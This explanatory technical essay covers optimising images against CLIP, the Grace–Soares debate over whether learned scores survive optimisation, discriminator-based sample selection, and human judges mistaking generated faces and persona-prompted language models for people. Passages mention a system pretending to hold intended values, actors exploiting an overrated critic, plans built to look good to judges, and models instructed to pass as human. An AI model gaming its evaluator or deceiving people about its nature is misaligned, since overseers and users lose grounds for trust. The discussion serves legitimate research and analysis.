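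When Fort and Whitaker optimised the pixels directly, they got noise-like patterns. Such a search often reaches a nearly perfect match with the target while the image means nothing to a person. Their own method writes the image as a sum of pictures P_r of different resolutions, from a single pixel to the full 224 × 224, each enlarged to full size:

I = ½ + ½·tanh(Σ_r resize(P_r))

The tanh function keeps the pixel values within the valid range. The search adjusts all the P_r at the same time. At every step, it makes 32 copies of the image, shifts them by up to 56 pixels in each direction, and adds random noise. It then scores the copies and averages the results over three versions of CLIP. After 100 steps, the search produced coherent pictures of a volcanic eruption in Iceland and of Cambridge on a winter night, among many others.

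Fort and Whitaker compared three versions of the search on one prompt. Direct pixel optimisation produced an adversarial pattern. Adding the altered copies and the extra CLIP models produced some structure but no coherent scene. The full method, which also uses many resolutions, produced a natural-looking image. They report that neither the altered copies nor the multiple resolutions are enough alone, and that the extra CLIP models help only slightly.

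Averaging the score over altered copies changes what the search maximises. A pattern that works only when every pixel is in exactly the right place loses its effect when the image shifts, so its average score is low. Using several resolutions changes only which images the search reaches first. It excludes no image, because the full-size component could draw any picture by itself, including the noise pattern from the direct search.

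A rough calculation shows how strong this preference is. Each value in an r × r component covers about (224/r)² pixels of the final image. It gathers the slope of the score from all of them and passes its change on to all of them, so a step in this component moves a smooth pattern about (224/r)² times further than a direct step on the pixels would. A wave with k cycles across the image needs a component with r of at least 2k. If the search uses every resolution from 1 to 224, adding up the components that can draw the wave gives a total speed-up of

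G(k) ≈ 224²·Σ 1/r², for r from 2k to 224

This is about 2,300 for a wave with 10 cycles and 28 for one with 100. The search produces broad shapes long before fine noise can build up, and stopping after 100 steps keeps the noise from catching up.

The same calculation weakens one piece of Fort and Whitaker's evidence. In natural photographs, the strength of a pattern, measured as power, falls roughly with the square of its frequency. Their images have this property, which they take as a sign that the method leads to realistic solutions. But G(k) falls roughly as 1/k for broad patterns, so if the score's slope were equally strong at all scales, the power in the first step would fall about as fast as in natural photographs, or faster, whatever CLIP had learned. Random noise filtered this way has the same spectrum and looks like clouds. The recognisable volcanoes and buildings are better evidence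 that CLIP contributed something.

The search still exploited CLIP's weaknesses. CLIP gives a high score to an image with the description written on it, so Fort and Whitaker added a penalty for similarity to the phrase "Optical Character Recognition". Another penalty, on "multiple exposure", stopped the search from overlaying several images. Some versions of CLIP gave particularly bad results for no obvious reason. Fort and Whitaker also say they have no complete theory of why the resolutions suppress adversarial patterns so well.

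### Noses, boredom and the face generator

The dispute over face-like images began with *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Grace, 2022), an essay examining the argument that highly capable AI systems would probably have goals disastrous for people. One step in that argument is that human values are fragile. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, had illustrated this by leaving one element out of a description of what people want. If the description omitted boredom, for example, the best possible future by that description might be one perfect moment repeated forever.

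Grace objected that this shows only what happens when an entire component is missing, and is little evidence about the effect of small errors. By the same reasoning, human faces would be fragile, because a face without a nose looks badly wrong. Yet machine-learning systems trained on photographs don't leave out whole features like the nose. As evidence, she showed eight faces, not specially chosen, from This Person Does Not Exist, a website that displays faces made by a StyleGAN generator. Almost none of the site's faces had obvious anatomical errors, although she had once seen one made of neon green goo. A person writing down human values from memory may forget boredom, just as a child drawing a face from memory may forget the nose, but a system that learns from many examples is less likely to omit either.

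Her argument was about how far learned values would be from human ones, and she named two sources of error. The first is a limited number of training examples, and more data can reduce this error. The face images are evidence only about this first source. The second is a system that only pretends to have the intended values, in which case the gap could be arbitrarily large.

They are limited evidence even there. If one face in ten were bad, there would still be a 43% chance (0.9⁸) of seeing eight good ones in a row, though Grace had looked at more than eight. A more serious problem is that checking faces one by one can't reveal which kinds of people the generator never produces, even if every face has a nose. The tests for mode collapse showed that a generator can lose variety while its individual pictures look as good as before or better.

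After the essay appeared on a discussion forum in October 2022, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risk, replied that Grace was looking at the wrong images. He argued that a sample from the generator shows what the system does under ordinary conditions, whereas a powerful AI with a goal would look for whatever satisfies the goal best. The relevant image is therefore the one the model rates as most face-like. He expected that image to be monstrous, and said he would be reassured only when it looked human.

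### What the centre of StyleGAN's latent space shows

One critic replied that the request for the most face-like image was confused. The critic argued that a machine-learning researcher would naturally take it to mean the face at the most probable point in the generator's latent space, the space of random inputs z. StyleGAN's z consists of 512 numbers drawn from bell curves, and its most probable point is where they are all zero. The critic put this input into StyleGAN2-ADA, a version of StyleGAN2 for smaller datasets, and got an ordinary human face.

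The picture shows that the generator works well on an unusual input. Practically no random draw lands near the centre of a 512-dimensional bell curve. StyleGAN2 also rescales every z to the same length, about 22.6, so during training the generator receives only points on a sphere, never the centre.

But the most probable input need not give the most probable image, let alone the most face-like one. Suppose each number in z is replaced by the fraction of the bell curve that lies below it. The new numbers are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the generator can convert them back before using them. It then makes the same faces as often as before, but no input is more probable than any other. The centre was the most probable input only because of how the designers chose to supply randomness.

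People often use a related centre to improve samples. StyleGAN first converts z into a second list of 512 numbers, w, and the average of w over many random inputs, w̄, also gives an ordinary face. The "truncation trick" moves each w towards this average:

w' = w̄ + ψ·(w − w̄)

With ψ = 1 nothing changes, and with ψ = 0 every input gives the same average face. Values in between produce fewer malformed faces but also less variety. The method helps because the generator has learned the region around w̄ well. It doesn't search for a high score, so its success isn't evidence for or against Soares's prediction.

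The critic made the same claim about diffusion models. Here too, the most probable starting noise doesn't necessarily produce the most probable image. When Karczewski and colleagues later searched diffusion models for the most probable images, they found cartoons, blurry pictures and blank images.

### A goal must withstand search

Soares's defenders answered that producing typical samples is different from specifying a goal. Someone who wants an excellent essay needs a measure of quality that still works when a writer or a machine tries hard to score well on it. The most probable essay is no help to them. Matching the typical members of a distribution is much easier than scoring every possible output correctly, and success at the first is little evidence of success at the second.

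Suppose a scoring model makes a gross error on one image in a million, and that these are the images it rates highest. Someone who scores randomly drawn images will find such an error about once in a million draws, while a search for the highest score, if it works well, will find one every time.

A critic questioned whether optimisation could "break" a scoring function, since a stronger search gives better results according to that function. The defender replied that the problem is that the score keeps rising while the quality it should measure falls. Fort and Whitaker's direct pixel search is a clear example, because it found an image that scored as a nearly perfect match to the description but that nobody would recognise. The search also comes closer than Porres's experiment to what Soares described, because it maximises a final score rather than the response of an internal layer. Its result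 is arguably further from a natural face than "monstrous" suggests, since a monstrous face would still be recognisable as a face.

The result doesn't settle what a search against a face discriminator would produce. A GAN discriminator is trained on many of its generator's failures, and Santhanam and Grnarova found that discriminators can detect some faint perturbations that were absent from their training data. One participant in the dispute predicted that the image with the highest discriminator score would look at least as strange as DeepDream's pictures, but said they had not tried it.

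Such an image would also be a poor test of face-likeness, because a discriminator gives high scores to whatever the generator produces too rarely. If the generator made too few hats, adding a hat could raise an image's score without making it more face-like. A classifier that separates faces from other objects would be closer to what Soares meant, though searching for its highest score could fail in the same way.

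Grace's defenders said her point was that learned models don't omit the important parts of a complicated concept. She had never claimed that face classifiers or discriminators could withstand a determined search, they said, so Soares had answered a different claim. One defender asked why an AI system would search for the highest score at all. If developers trained a system to make business plans the way GANs learn to make faces, this defender argued, its mistakes should resemble those of a face generator, and nobody would need to turn the discriminator into a goal.

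Others replied that much of machine learning does search against a learned score. In one common form of reinforcement learning, an "actor" chooses actions and a "critic" learns to estimate how good they are, much like a generator and a discriminator. If the critic stops receiving correct labels while the actor keeps learning, the actor can drift towards actions that the critic overrates. An opponent called the frozen discriminator a straw man because developers could keep training it alongside the generator.

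This remedy is easier to apply to faces than to plans. A GAN's training program knows which images came from the generator, so it can label each new fake correctly and automatically. Plans are harder to label because their consequences may take years to appear or remain hidden. One participant in a separate discussion of the essay said that people can judge a picture of a face almost perfectly, but may be unable to tell whether an action in the world achieved its goal. Experiments in which people rate generated portraits cast doubt on whether they judge faces that well. The difficulty of labeling plans is still where the analogy between faces and values is weakest, whichever image counts as the most face-like.

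### Guidance as restrained optimisation

Much of the later exchange was about diffusion models, which by 2022 were replacing GANs for making images from text. A critic argued that Soares's objection didn't apply to them. A diffusion model isn't trained against a discriminator, and using more computation gives more realistic images, not images with more extreme scores. A defender agreed that an ordinary diffusion model trained on faces doesn't maximise face-likeness, but said this made it the wrong comparison for a system that pursues a goal.

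The two sides came closer over guidance, a technique that steers a diffusion model with a separate score. Let p(x) be the probability of an image under the diffusion model and c(x) the probability, according to a classifier, that it fits the request. Guidance aims to sample from

p_s(x) ∝ p(x)·c(x)^s

where s sets the strength. With s = 0 the classifier has no influence. With s = 1 the result follows Bayes' rule and gives typical images that fit the request, if both models are accurate. As s grows, the classifier's preferences count for more and the realism of the image for less.

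Guidance is therefore a restrained form of optimisation. Among all distributions q, p_s is the one that maximises

s·E_q[log c(x)] − KL(q, p)

The first term rewards a high score, and the second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, penalises departures from the diffusion model's ordinary output. More computation at a fixed s brings the samples closer to p_s without pushing the score any higher, which supports the critic's view of diffusion models. Raising s does increase the score, and both sides accepted that a large enough s gives bizarre images. The critic compared this to building a good system and then deliberately crippling it, while the defender thought it showed that the images had looked right only because the penalty kept them close to the model's ordinary output.

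The amount of restraint needed depends on the score. In the earlier example, where a discriminator compared the bell curve N(0, 1) with a generator that had too little spread, the density ratio was 0.8·exp(0.28x²). If this ratio replaces c in guiding samples from N(0, 1), the spread of the samples rises from 1 to about 1.5 with s = 1, and to about 2.5 with s = 1.5. The restraint fails from about s = 1.78, where the reward for extreme values starts to grow as fast as the penalty. The distribution p_s then no longer exists, and a search would head towards infinity. A score with an upper limit, such as a probability, can't cause this, but it can still favour images that the diffusion model would almost never produce.

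The defender's main objection was that guidance achieves realism by staying close to what is typical. This matters little when the request is for a face, because the training data contain plenty of faces. The defender predicted that a diffusion model trained on every kind of image except faces, and then guided by a face classifier, would produce nightmarish faces or none. A planner restrained in the same way would have trouble finding the best plans if they are unlike anything people have tried before. The critic replied that a planning model could learn from its own simulated plans and so gradually extend what counts as typical.

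They also disagreed about what failure would look like. The critic thought too much guidance would produce an unrealistic plan that wouldn't work. The critic saw the danger in a realistic plan for the wrong outcome, like a lifelike picture of a corpse when asked for a happy child, and thought a better classifier would prevent it. The defender doubted that better classifiers would be enough, because even perfectly careful human judges could approve a plan designed to look good to them.

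At one point the critic also said that a discriminator holds too little information to generate good images, because it learns only the boundaries between categories. Fort and Whitaker's pictures are evidence against this. CLIP was not trained to make images, yet a search that merely favoured broad shapes over fine detail used it to produce recognisable volcanoes, city skylines and national flags, although Fort and Whitaker acknowledge that the flags were far from perfect.

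## Choosing the best samples with a trained discriminator

A developer can draw many samples from a finished generator and use a discriminator's scores to decide which to keep. Because this method only selects from what the generator already produces, it can't introduce the noise patterns that a search over pixels finds. Keeping only the highest-scoring samples makes the output less varied, but keeping each sample with a probability proportional to its density ratio can, under ideal conditions, turn a faulty generator's output into exact draws from the data distribution.

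### Ranking and reweighting

Take the generator with too much spread, N(0, 1.25²), and real data from N(0, 1). The density ratio is r(x) = 1.25·exp(−0.18x²), and its largest value, M = 1.25, is at 0. Rejection sampling, a standard method in statistics, accepts a draw x with probability

a(x) = r(x)/M = exp(−0.18x²)

Rejection sampling always keeps a draw at 0, and it keeps 49% of draws at 2 and 6% of draws at 4. The accepted draws have density proportional to q(x)·a(x) = p(x)/M, so they follow N(0, 1) exactly. It accepts 1/M of all draws, or 80%.

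Ranking the draws by score and keeping the top 80% instead gives the same number of samples, but all of them lie within 1.6 of 0, while about 11% of real values lie farther out. The kept draws have a spread of 0.83 instead of 1, so they are too narrow, although the generator's original draws were too wide. Keeping a smaller share narrows them further, and the top 1% all lie within 0.016 of 0.

The exact method cannot be used with the narrow generator, N(0, 0.8²), because its ratio, 0.8·exp(0.28x²), grows without limit, so there is no M to divide by. One could estimate M from the largest ratio among 10,000 trial draws. The most extreme of these draws usually lies about 3.1 from 0, which gives an M of about 12. The method then keeps about one draw in 12 and still returns too few values beyond 3.1, because an acceptance probability cannot exceed 1. A million trial draws would raise that limit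 to about 3.9, but the method would then keep only about one draw in 58.

Even when M exists, it can be too large for rejection sampling to be practical in high dimensions. If the wide generator's error repeats over 512 coordinates, M is 1.25⁵¹², and rejection sampling keeps about one draw in 4 × 10⁴⁹. The highest score is still at the centre, but no real samples occur there, and the generator's draws lie about 28 units away. The highest-scoring of a million draws would lie about 24.2 units from the centre, just inside the range of 20.5 to 24.7 that holds nearly all real samples. Mild selection can therefore make samples more realistic, even though an unlimited search for the highest score would make them unrealistic.

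### Discriminator rejection sampling

*Discriminator Rejection Sampling* (Azadi, Olsson and colleagues, 2018) applied rejection sampling to GANs. A discriminator usually computes an unbounded number, the logit L(x), then converts it into a probability. For an optimal discriminator, the logit is the logarithm of the density ratio, so the acceptance probability is exp(L(x) − L_max), where L_max is the highest logit any sample can get.

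In practice, Azadi and colleagues first train the discriminator further, until its performance on held-out data stops improving. They estimate L_max from 10,000 generated samples and raise it whenever a later sample exceeds it. This alone would reject nearly everything, since 98.9% of 20,000 generated images in one check had an acceptance probability below one in 10,000. They therefore multiply the odds of acceptance by a constant, chosen for each batch so that a sample at a given percentile, such as the 80th, has a 50% chance of acceptance. This makes the method a compromise between reweighting and a cut-off, because low-scoring samples are still accepted roughly in proportion to their ratio, while the best ones all have an acceptance probability close to 1.

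The first test used 25 narrow clusters arranged in a 5 × 5 grid. Azadi and colleagues counted a sample as good if it fell within four standard deviations of a cluster's centre. Selection raised the share of good samples from 70% to 90%, and the average number of clusters reached stayed at 24.8. A hard threshold with the same acceptance rate missed five clusters completely. Without the extra discriminator training, the threshold reached only four clusters, although it gave the largest share of good samples of all the versions. A threshold removes any real kind of output that the generator makes too often, because such outputs have a low ratio.

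On ImageNet they used SAGAN, then the leading GAN for that dataset. Its training loss doesn't yield probabilities, so they added a layer to the discriminator and trained it on 10,000 real and 10,000 generated images. For their improved version of SAGAN, selection lowered FID from 14.79 to 13.57 (the abstract gives 13.75). The Inception Score, which is high when a pretrained classifier confidently assigns each image to a class and the images cover many classes, rose from 62.4 to 76.1.

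Selection improved the Inception Score by 22% and FID by 8%, which suggests that it improved recognisability more than the match to the data. The Inception Score doesn't penalise a lack of variety within a class, so a selector that kept only the most typical-looking dogs would also score well.

### The Metropolis–Hastings GAN

Turner, Hung and colleagues (2018), in *Metropolis-Hastings Generative Adversarial Networks*, objected that the adjusted odds make rejection sampling miss the data distribution even with a perfect discriminator. Their alternative needs no M, because it compares samples with each other. It starts from a real image x and repeats the following step, usually 640 times:

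1. Draw a new image x′ from the generator.
2. Replace x by x′ with probability min(1, r(x′)/r(x)), where r = D/(1 − D).

The procedure outputs the last image. If no generated image has replaced the real one by then, the procedure starts again from a generated image, so it never outputs a training photograph. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that these restarts could introduce a small bias.

The chain always moves to a better-scoring image and sometimes moves to a worse one, so it doesn't simply climb to the top score. Rare outputs get their proper weight because the chain stays on them longer. With the narrow generator, a chain that reaches the value 4, where the ratio is about 71, stays there for about 70 steps on average. The generator must still produce such values occasionally. In a one-dimensional test, Turner and colleagues used a generator that had lost one of four clusters. Their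 method rebuilt the cluster from the few draws in the generator's tail, but failed at the far edge, where draws were exponentially rare. Rejection sampling with adjusted odds missed the cluster.

The method needs accurate ratios, and a discriminator can rank images well while its probabilities are far off. Turner and colleagues tested this on held-out images with labels y, 1 for real and 0 for generated:

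Z = Σ(y − D(x)) / √Σ D(x)(1 − D(x))

If the discriminator's probabilities are right, the test statistic Z should behave like a draw from N(0, 1). For a DCGAN trained on CIFAR-10, Z ranged from −77.57 to 48.98 over 60 passes through the data. A curve fitted on held-out data then corrected the discriminator by mapping its score to the actual share of real images at that score. After this correction, Z stayed between −2.91 and 3.60, close to the limit of 3.35 set for 60 tests. An uninformative discriminator can also pass the test, since one that always outputs ½ passes on an even mix of real and generated images. A discriminator trained on faces did roughly this during an unstable stretch of training.

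The Inception Scores separate the effect of this correction from that of the sampling rule. WGAN, another GAN design, has no uncorrected entries because its discriminator doesn't output probabilities.

| Method | DCGAN, CIFAR-10 | DCGAN, CelebA | WGAN, CIFAR-10 | WGAN, CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generator alone | 2.88 | 2.33 | 3.07 | 2.79 |
| Rejection sampling | 2.98 | 2.51 | – | – |
| Rejection sampling, corrected | 3.07 | 2.87 | 3.14 | 2.86 |
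| Metropolis–Hastings | 3.11 | 2.68 | – | – |
| Metropolis–Hastings, corrected | 3.38 | 3.11 | 3.31 | 2.89 |

On CelebA, correcting the probabilities helped rejection sampling more than switching to the new rule did. But the Inception Score is an odd measure for faces, because its classifier was trained to recognise ImageNet's objects and animals.

Turner and colleagues also applied the method to a GAN that produces large, often photorealistic faces. Five people marked images as warped or acceptable. Only the plain generator's face was warped in five of 16 comparisons, and only the selected face was warped in none. The difference is statistically significant (p = 0.013) but rests on very few images. On the 25 clusters, where variety can be measured, the method's samples were spread about five times more evenly than those from rejection sampling, by a measure based on the Jensen–Shannon divergence.

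The correction has a limit that these tests don't measure. It replaces each score with the average ratio of all images with that score, so the output has the right distribution of scores, but images with equal scores stay in the generator's proportions. If the discriminator gives two breeds of dog the same score and the generator makes one of them ten times too often, selection doesn't correct the imbalance.

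### Discriminators that memorise their photographs

All this assumes that the discriminator has learned something about real images in general, but *Large Scale GAN Training for High Fidelity Natural Image Synthesis* (Brock, Donahue and Simonyan, 2018) gives reason to doubt this. The paper's model, BigGAN, greatly improved image quality on ImageNet. Its discriminators classified more than 98% of the training images correctly, but only 50–55% of the validation images, which came from the same source but were not used in training. Brock and colleagues concluded that the discriminator memorises its training set. They did not consider this a fault, because its job is to give the generator a useful signal. Attempts to limit memorisation by using a smaller discriminator or randomly switching off parts of it made the results worse.

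They call 50–55% no better than random guessing, but the validation set contains only real photographs, so a discriminator that called everything real would score 100%. The score is informative only when compared with how often the same discriminator calls generated images real. Its training loss approached zero, which implies that it rarely did. A discriminator that accepts half of all new photographs and almost no generated images can still distinguish between the two to some extent. However, it would estimate the density ratio badly, because it assigns a low ratio to half of the real images it hasn't seen.

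A forum post, *GAN Discriminators Don’t Generalize?*, raised the opposite puzzle. If the discriminator had memorised its training photographs and rejected everything else, it should have scored near 0% on new ones. The poster eventually came to think that the discriminator's scores are close to meaningless for images unlike either the training photographs or the generator's output. In the discussion, Gwern, a pseudonymous writer who had trained many GANs on anime faces, offered another explanation as a guess. The discriminator might learn a fuzzy region around each photograph and push the generator away from it. The generator would then be unable to copy the photographs, but would learn to make plausible images near them.

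His own trials had seemed to support memorisation. He used a StyleGAN discriminator to rank training images so that he could delete the worst, but it ranked some odd images among the best. It rated some images as definitely real even though they showed a whole figure instead of only a face. He added in the discussion that he had recently learned he had implemented the ranking wrongly, and that it worked much better once fixed. The people who told him about the error still found that the ranking did not match realism well.

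The density ratio would predict some of this even without memorisation, because a face generator almost never draws a whole body. His tutorial, *Making Anime Faces With StyleGAN*, advises checking the top-ranked images as well as the bottom ones. StyleGAN2's discriminator compares images within a batch, so the tutorial also includes a script by Shao Xuning that averages each image's score over several random batches.

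The tutorial also describes research from 2020 that followed discriminators through training. Their accuracy on held-out images fell steadily while their accuracy on training images rose. Training on randomly altered copies of all images, real and generated, narrowed this gap and improved the generator. Without such copies, the final discriminator may be the worst for selecting samples, because it has memorised the most.

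A discriminator that has memorised its training images may still be useful for selecting samples, since the methods above use held-out data. If it can't separate new photographs from generated images at all, the correction by Turner and colleagues turns every score into about ½, and the sampler accepts everything. BigGAN's discriminator seems to retain some useful information, however. *Metropolis-Hastings view on variational inference and adversarial training* (2018), which independently proposed much the same sampler, retrained only the last layer of that discriminator and reported better samples.

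Training a generator further against such a discriminator is much riskier than using the discriminator to select samples. When Brock and colleagues froze BigGAN's discriminator and kept updating the generator, the generator collapsed immediately, and the discriminator's loss, normally between 0 and 3, rose above 300.

### The typicality test

Even a perfect discriminator can only select from what the generator makes. *Intriguing Properties of Modern GANs* examined whether good generators can make images like those in their training data. One experiment searched a generator's inputs for the input z that best reproduced a given picture. The search succeeded almost perfectly for the generator's own images. For training photographs of birds, it found realistic pictures of different birds, with errors about ten times larger. A generator trained only on herons could reproduce some pictures of house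 numbers better than pictures of herons.

The paper then applied the typicality test of Nalisnick and colleagues. This tests a set of N images at once and asks whether their average log-density is as close to the model's usual value as a set of the model's own samples would be:

|(1/N)·Σ log q(xᵢ) + H| ≤ ε

Here H is the model's entropy, the average of −log q over its own samples. The researchers estimated H from generated images and chose ε so that 95% of sets of 50 generated images would pass. A set can fail by being too probable or too improbable.

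A GAN doesn't provide the density q, and its images form a thin surface in the space of all pictures, so nearly every photograph would have density zero. The researchers therefore treated each image as a generated picture plus random pixel noise. They set the noise level to the average error in reproducing training photographs, then estimated q by combining the contributions of many inputs z. For every GAN they tested, the training images fell outside the typical set, and pictures of house numbers sometimes came closer to it than they did.

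The generators were strong. StyleGAN-XL had an FID of 1.94 on ImageNet, and the models appeared to cover the full variety of their data. The result is not clear-cut, though, because it depends on the assumed noise, which counts a small shift of a feather as an error like any other. The comparison is also fair only if the generated images carry the same noise. Without it, they would fit the noisy model better than its own samples do, and training photographs would look untypical partly for that reason. The search for matching inputs doesn't depend on the assumed noise, and it supports the same conclusion. If real photographs lie off the generator's surface, the density ratio is infinite there, and no acceptance rule can recover the data exactly.

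### Selection on a budget

Later work gave up on exact recovery and looked for the best result at a fixed cost. Verine, Pydi and colleagues (2023), in *Optimal Budgeted Rejection Sampling for Generative Models*, proved that if a user can afford K draws for each one kept, the best rule is

a(x) = min(r(x)/m, 1)

with m chosen so that the acceptance rate is 1/K. The proof covers a finite set of possible outputs. The same rule is best for a whole family of measures of difference, including the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

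This rule also gives usable results for the narrow generator. With K = 2, m is about 1.95, and the distribution of kept values has exactly the right shape within about 1.8 of 0. The share of values farther out is 5.1% for the kept values, compared with 7.4% for real values and 2.6% for the generator's output before selection.

On the 25 clusters, the rule raised precision from 56% to 92.5% while keeping about one in every 2.6 samples. The two earlier methods reached about 90% at a similar acceptance rate, and Metropolis–Hastings took 14 times as long. The rule also improved a diffusion model on CIFAR-10, lowering its FID from 1.97 to 1.58 with half the samples kept. Keeping only a quarter lowered it to just 1.57, and recall hardly changed.

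Verine and colleagues also trained generators with the later selection in mind. This training favours generators that produce a wide range of samples, because selection can remove unwanted samples but can't add kinds that the generator never produces. It raised the recall of a BigGAN on ImageNet from 34% to 46% and lowered its precision from 27.8% to 26.8%.

Researchers have since used the idea for more than selecting images. *Implicit Variational Rejection Sampling* (2026) uses a discriminator to accept or reject samples when approximating a probability distribution over hidden variables. It found that the discriminator needs only five to ten training passes between updates and does not have to converge fully. *Learning To Sample From Diffusion Models Via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses classifier-based ratios to learn how to run a diffusion model's denoising steps.

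The discriminator can also steer a diffusion model while it is still forming an image. At each step, the program adds the slope of the estimated log-ratio to the model's own direction of change. This demands more of the discriminator than selection does, because selection uses only the log-ratio's value. A ripple of height 0.01 in the log-ratio barely affects which samples are kept, but its slope can exceed 100 if the ripple is fine enough.

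Verine, Le Bronnec and colleagues (2025) proved in *Improving Discriminator Guidance in Diffusion Models* that a discriminator can have an arbitrarily low classification loss and still steer the output arbitrarily far from the data. Memorisation makes this kind of failure likely. To separate generated images from real ones that are very close to them, the discriminator must change its score sharply over tiny distances, so the danger grows as the diffusion model improves. The researchers instead trained the discriminator to match the slope as well as the value, which improved image quality on CIFAR-10 and on sets of human and animal faces.

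## Faces and chat partners judged human more often than real people

People can also act as discriminators. In some experiments, they look at real and computer-made faces and say which are real. In others, they chat with a person and a program at the same time and say which is the person. Participants sometimes pick the imitation more often than the original. When this happens, the imitations must differ from the originals, because participants would pick perfect imitations only as often as the originals.

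### What a rate above one half proves

Suppose a judge sees one real item and one generated item in random order and must choose the real one. If both come from the same distribution, the judge has no information about which is real, so any rule will pick the generated item half the time on average. A rate clearly above one half therefore means the distributions differ, just as a rate clearly below it does. If judges pick the generated item 70% of the time, someone who reversed all their verdicts would be right 70% of the time.

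A win rate of one half proves much less, because judges who guess at random would produce it against any imitation. It is evidence of a good imitation only if the same judges can detect a cruder one.

An optimal discriminator never does worse than guessing, because it chooses the item with the higher density ratio. Judges who do worse must be using some other criterion, such as how average an item looks. In the earlier example, the real data follow N(0, 1) and the narrow generator follows N(0, 0.8²). A judge who picks the number closer to 0 as real chooses the generated one 57% of the time. If each item consists of ten such numbers and the judge picks the item closer to the centre, this rises to 75%. The optimal discriminator picks the item farther from the centre, so it is right 57% of the time with single numbers and 75% with sets of ten.

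When judges see one item at a time, the rate at which they call generated items real should be compared with the rate for real items rather than with one half, because some judges call nearly everything real. *Who are you?* (2026) cites a chat test in which judges took GPT-4 for a person in 49.7% of games, close to one half but well below the 66% for real people. The gap between these rates also sets a minimum for how far the distributions differ. If judges call 66% of generated items real but only 51% of real ones, at least 15% of the generated items would have to change before the two distributions could match.

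Removing only the failed fakes can weaken the argument, because the result then describes the remaining fakes and not everything the generator makes. Equal distributions stay equal if researchers apply the same rule to real and fake faces, for example by removing every face with a hat.

### Generated faces

In *AI-synthesized faces are indistinguishable from real faces and more trustworthy*, Nightingale and Farid (2022) asked people to tell StyleGAN2 faces from photographs, after screening the images for obvious rendering errors. They concluded that people can't distinguish the two, and participants rated the generated faces as more trustworthy.

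That conclusion covered faces of several races. Miller, Steward and colleagues (2023), in *AI Hyperrealism*, reanalysed the 315 participants' answers for White faces alone. Participants judged 69.5% of the generated faces human, but only 52.2% of the real ones. With equal numbers of each, their accuracy was about 41%, well below the 50% expected from guessing.

Miller and colleagues called this effect AI hyperrealism and tested it on 124 new participants, all White adults who had grown up in the United States. Half of the 200 faces were real, and each participant judged either male or female faces. Participants judged 65.9% of the generated faces to be human, compared with 51.1% of the real ones. The gap was larger for male faces (70.9% against 50.8%) than for female faces (60.7% against 51.4%). The images came from the earlier study, so this experiment only shows that the result holds with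 new participants.

The effect did not appear for people of colour, according to the University of Aberdeen's *AI faces look more real than actual human faces*. Amy Dawel, the senior researcher, attributes this to training data in which White faces are over-represented. When the team coded 1,046 random pictures from StyleGAN2's training set, 69% showed White people. The explanation is plausible but untested, and testing it would require a generator trained on a different mix of faces. The contrast between races rests on the older data, because the new experiment used only White faces.

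Participants were similarly confident about generated and real faces, and those who made the most errors were the most confident. Most of them were also more confident in their wrong answers than in their right ones. Keeping only the confident answers would therefore have lowered their accuracy.

### Features that misled the judges

To explain the judges' errors, Miller and colleagues had 610 other people rate the same faces on 14 attributes without telling them that some were artificial. For each attribute, they then combined how much it differed between generated and real faces with how strongly it predicted a "human" verdict in the first experiment. The last column below gives the result in standardised units. A positive number means that the attribute led judges to mistake generated faces for real ones, and a negative number means that it helped them judge correctly.

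| Attribute | Average rating, generated faces | Average rating, real faces | Push towards calling generated faces human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well proportioned | 71.1 | 50.2 | +0.47 |
| Familiar | 31.6 | 21.9 | +0.11 |
| Memorable | 43.9 | 55.3 | +0.10 |
| Attractive | 56.7 | 41.6 | −0.15 |

The judges' main error was to take regular proportions as a sign of a real person, when the generated faces had more regular proportions than the real ones. They were right to distrust attractive and very symmetrical faces, but distrusting smooth skin helped little because the generated faces had only slightly smoother skin.

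Raters also found the generated faces less distinctive, averaging 39.9 against 52.6 for real faces, and those ratings varied less from face to face. This fits a generator that makes too many average faces, like the narrow generator in the example. An optimal discriminator would rate a face lower for being average, whereas the human judges were more likely to judge a face real if it was familiar and easy to forget. Distinctiveness did not improve predictions of their judgements once the researchers had accounted for the other attributes. Some of the averageness may come from the truncation trick, which moves faces towards an average face, rather than from training.

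The judges had enough information to tell the real faces from the generated ones. A machine-learning model did so with 94% accuracy, according to Popular Science's *Some people think white AI-generated faces look more real than photographs*. *AI Hyperrealism* credits such high accuracy to the same attributes that had misled people.

StyleGAN2 learned from a neural discriminator without feedback from these participants, so its overly regular faces can't result from training to please them. But if a developer trained a generator on such judgments, the training would reward it for making faces even more regular and forgettable, and so less like real ones. The participants' distrust of attractive, symmetrical faces would counter this effect.

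### The three-party Turing test

In the test that Alan Turing proposed in 1950, an interrogator exchanges text messages with a person and a machine, and both try to convince the interrogator that they are the human. Jones and Bergen ran this test for *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (2026) with 126 psychology undergraduates and, separately, 158 people from Prolific, an online platform for paid research participants. The interrogator saw both chats side by side for up to five minutes and then judged which one was with the human. The typical game had eight messages. Participants took turns as interrogator and human witness.

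Some language models received only a short prompt containing the rules of the game, recent news, and an instruction to convince the interrogator that they were human. The "persona" version added an instruction to play an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. The study included ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, to check that interrogators could detect a crude imitation. The table gives the share of games in which interrogators chose the machine over the real person.

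| System | Prolific | Undergraduates | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, persona | 76% | 69% | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, persona | 65% | 45% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, short prompt | 47% | 26% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5, short prompt | 42% | 28% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 27% | 18% | 23% |
| GPT-4o, short prompt | 25% | 17% | 21% |

The persona prompt doubled GPT-4.5's win rate without any change to the model. Jones and Bergen count a system as passing if interrogators do no better than chance at picking out the person, and both persona versions met this standard. LLaMa's win rate was 65% among the Prolific participants, significantly above one half, but averaged 56% across both participant groups.

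Both groups judged GPT-4.5 to be the human significantly more than half the time, so its side of the conversation must have differed from that of the human witnesses. Jones and Bergen acknowledge that one could call this a failure of indistinguishability, but reply that people differ too, and that some real witnesses would also seem more human than others.

A program can be indistinguishable from one person and still fail to reproduce the variety of a group. Suppose one participant would win 73% of games against the rest. A program that copied this participant perfectly would also win 73%, and nobody could tell the two apart. But if the program replaced every witness, a varied group would become one person repeated, as in mode collapse. The persona prompt similarly assigns the same character in every game. Jones and Bergen suggest that people might have matched GPT-4.5 if they too had played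 an introverted 19-year-old who uses slang.

This character was less typical of the Prolific participants, whose average age was 39, than of the undergraduates, who averaged 21. Yet the Prolific interrogators judged it human more often. They were worse at detecting every system, including ELIZA, so the character's age may not have mattered.

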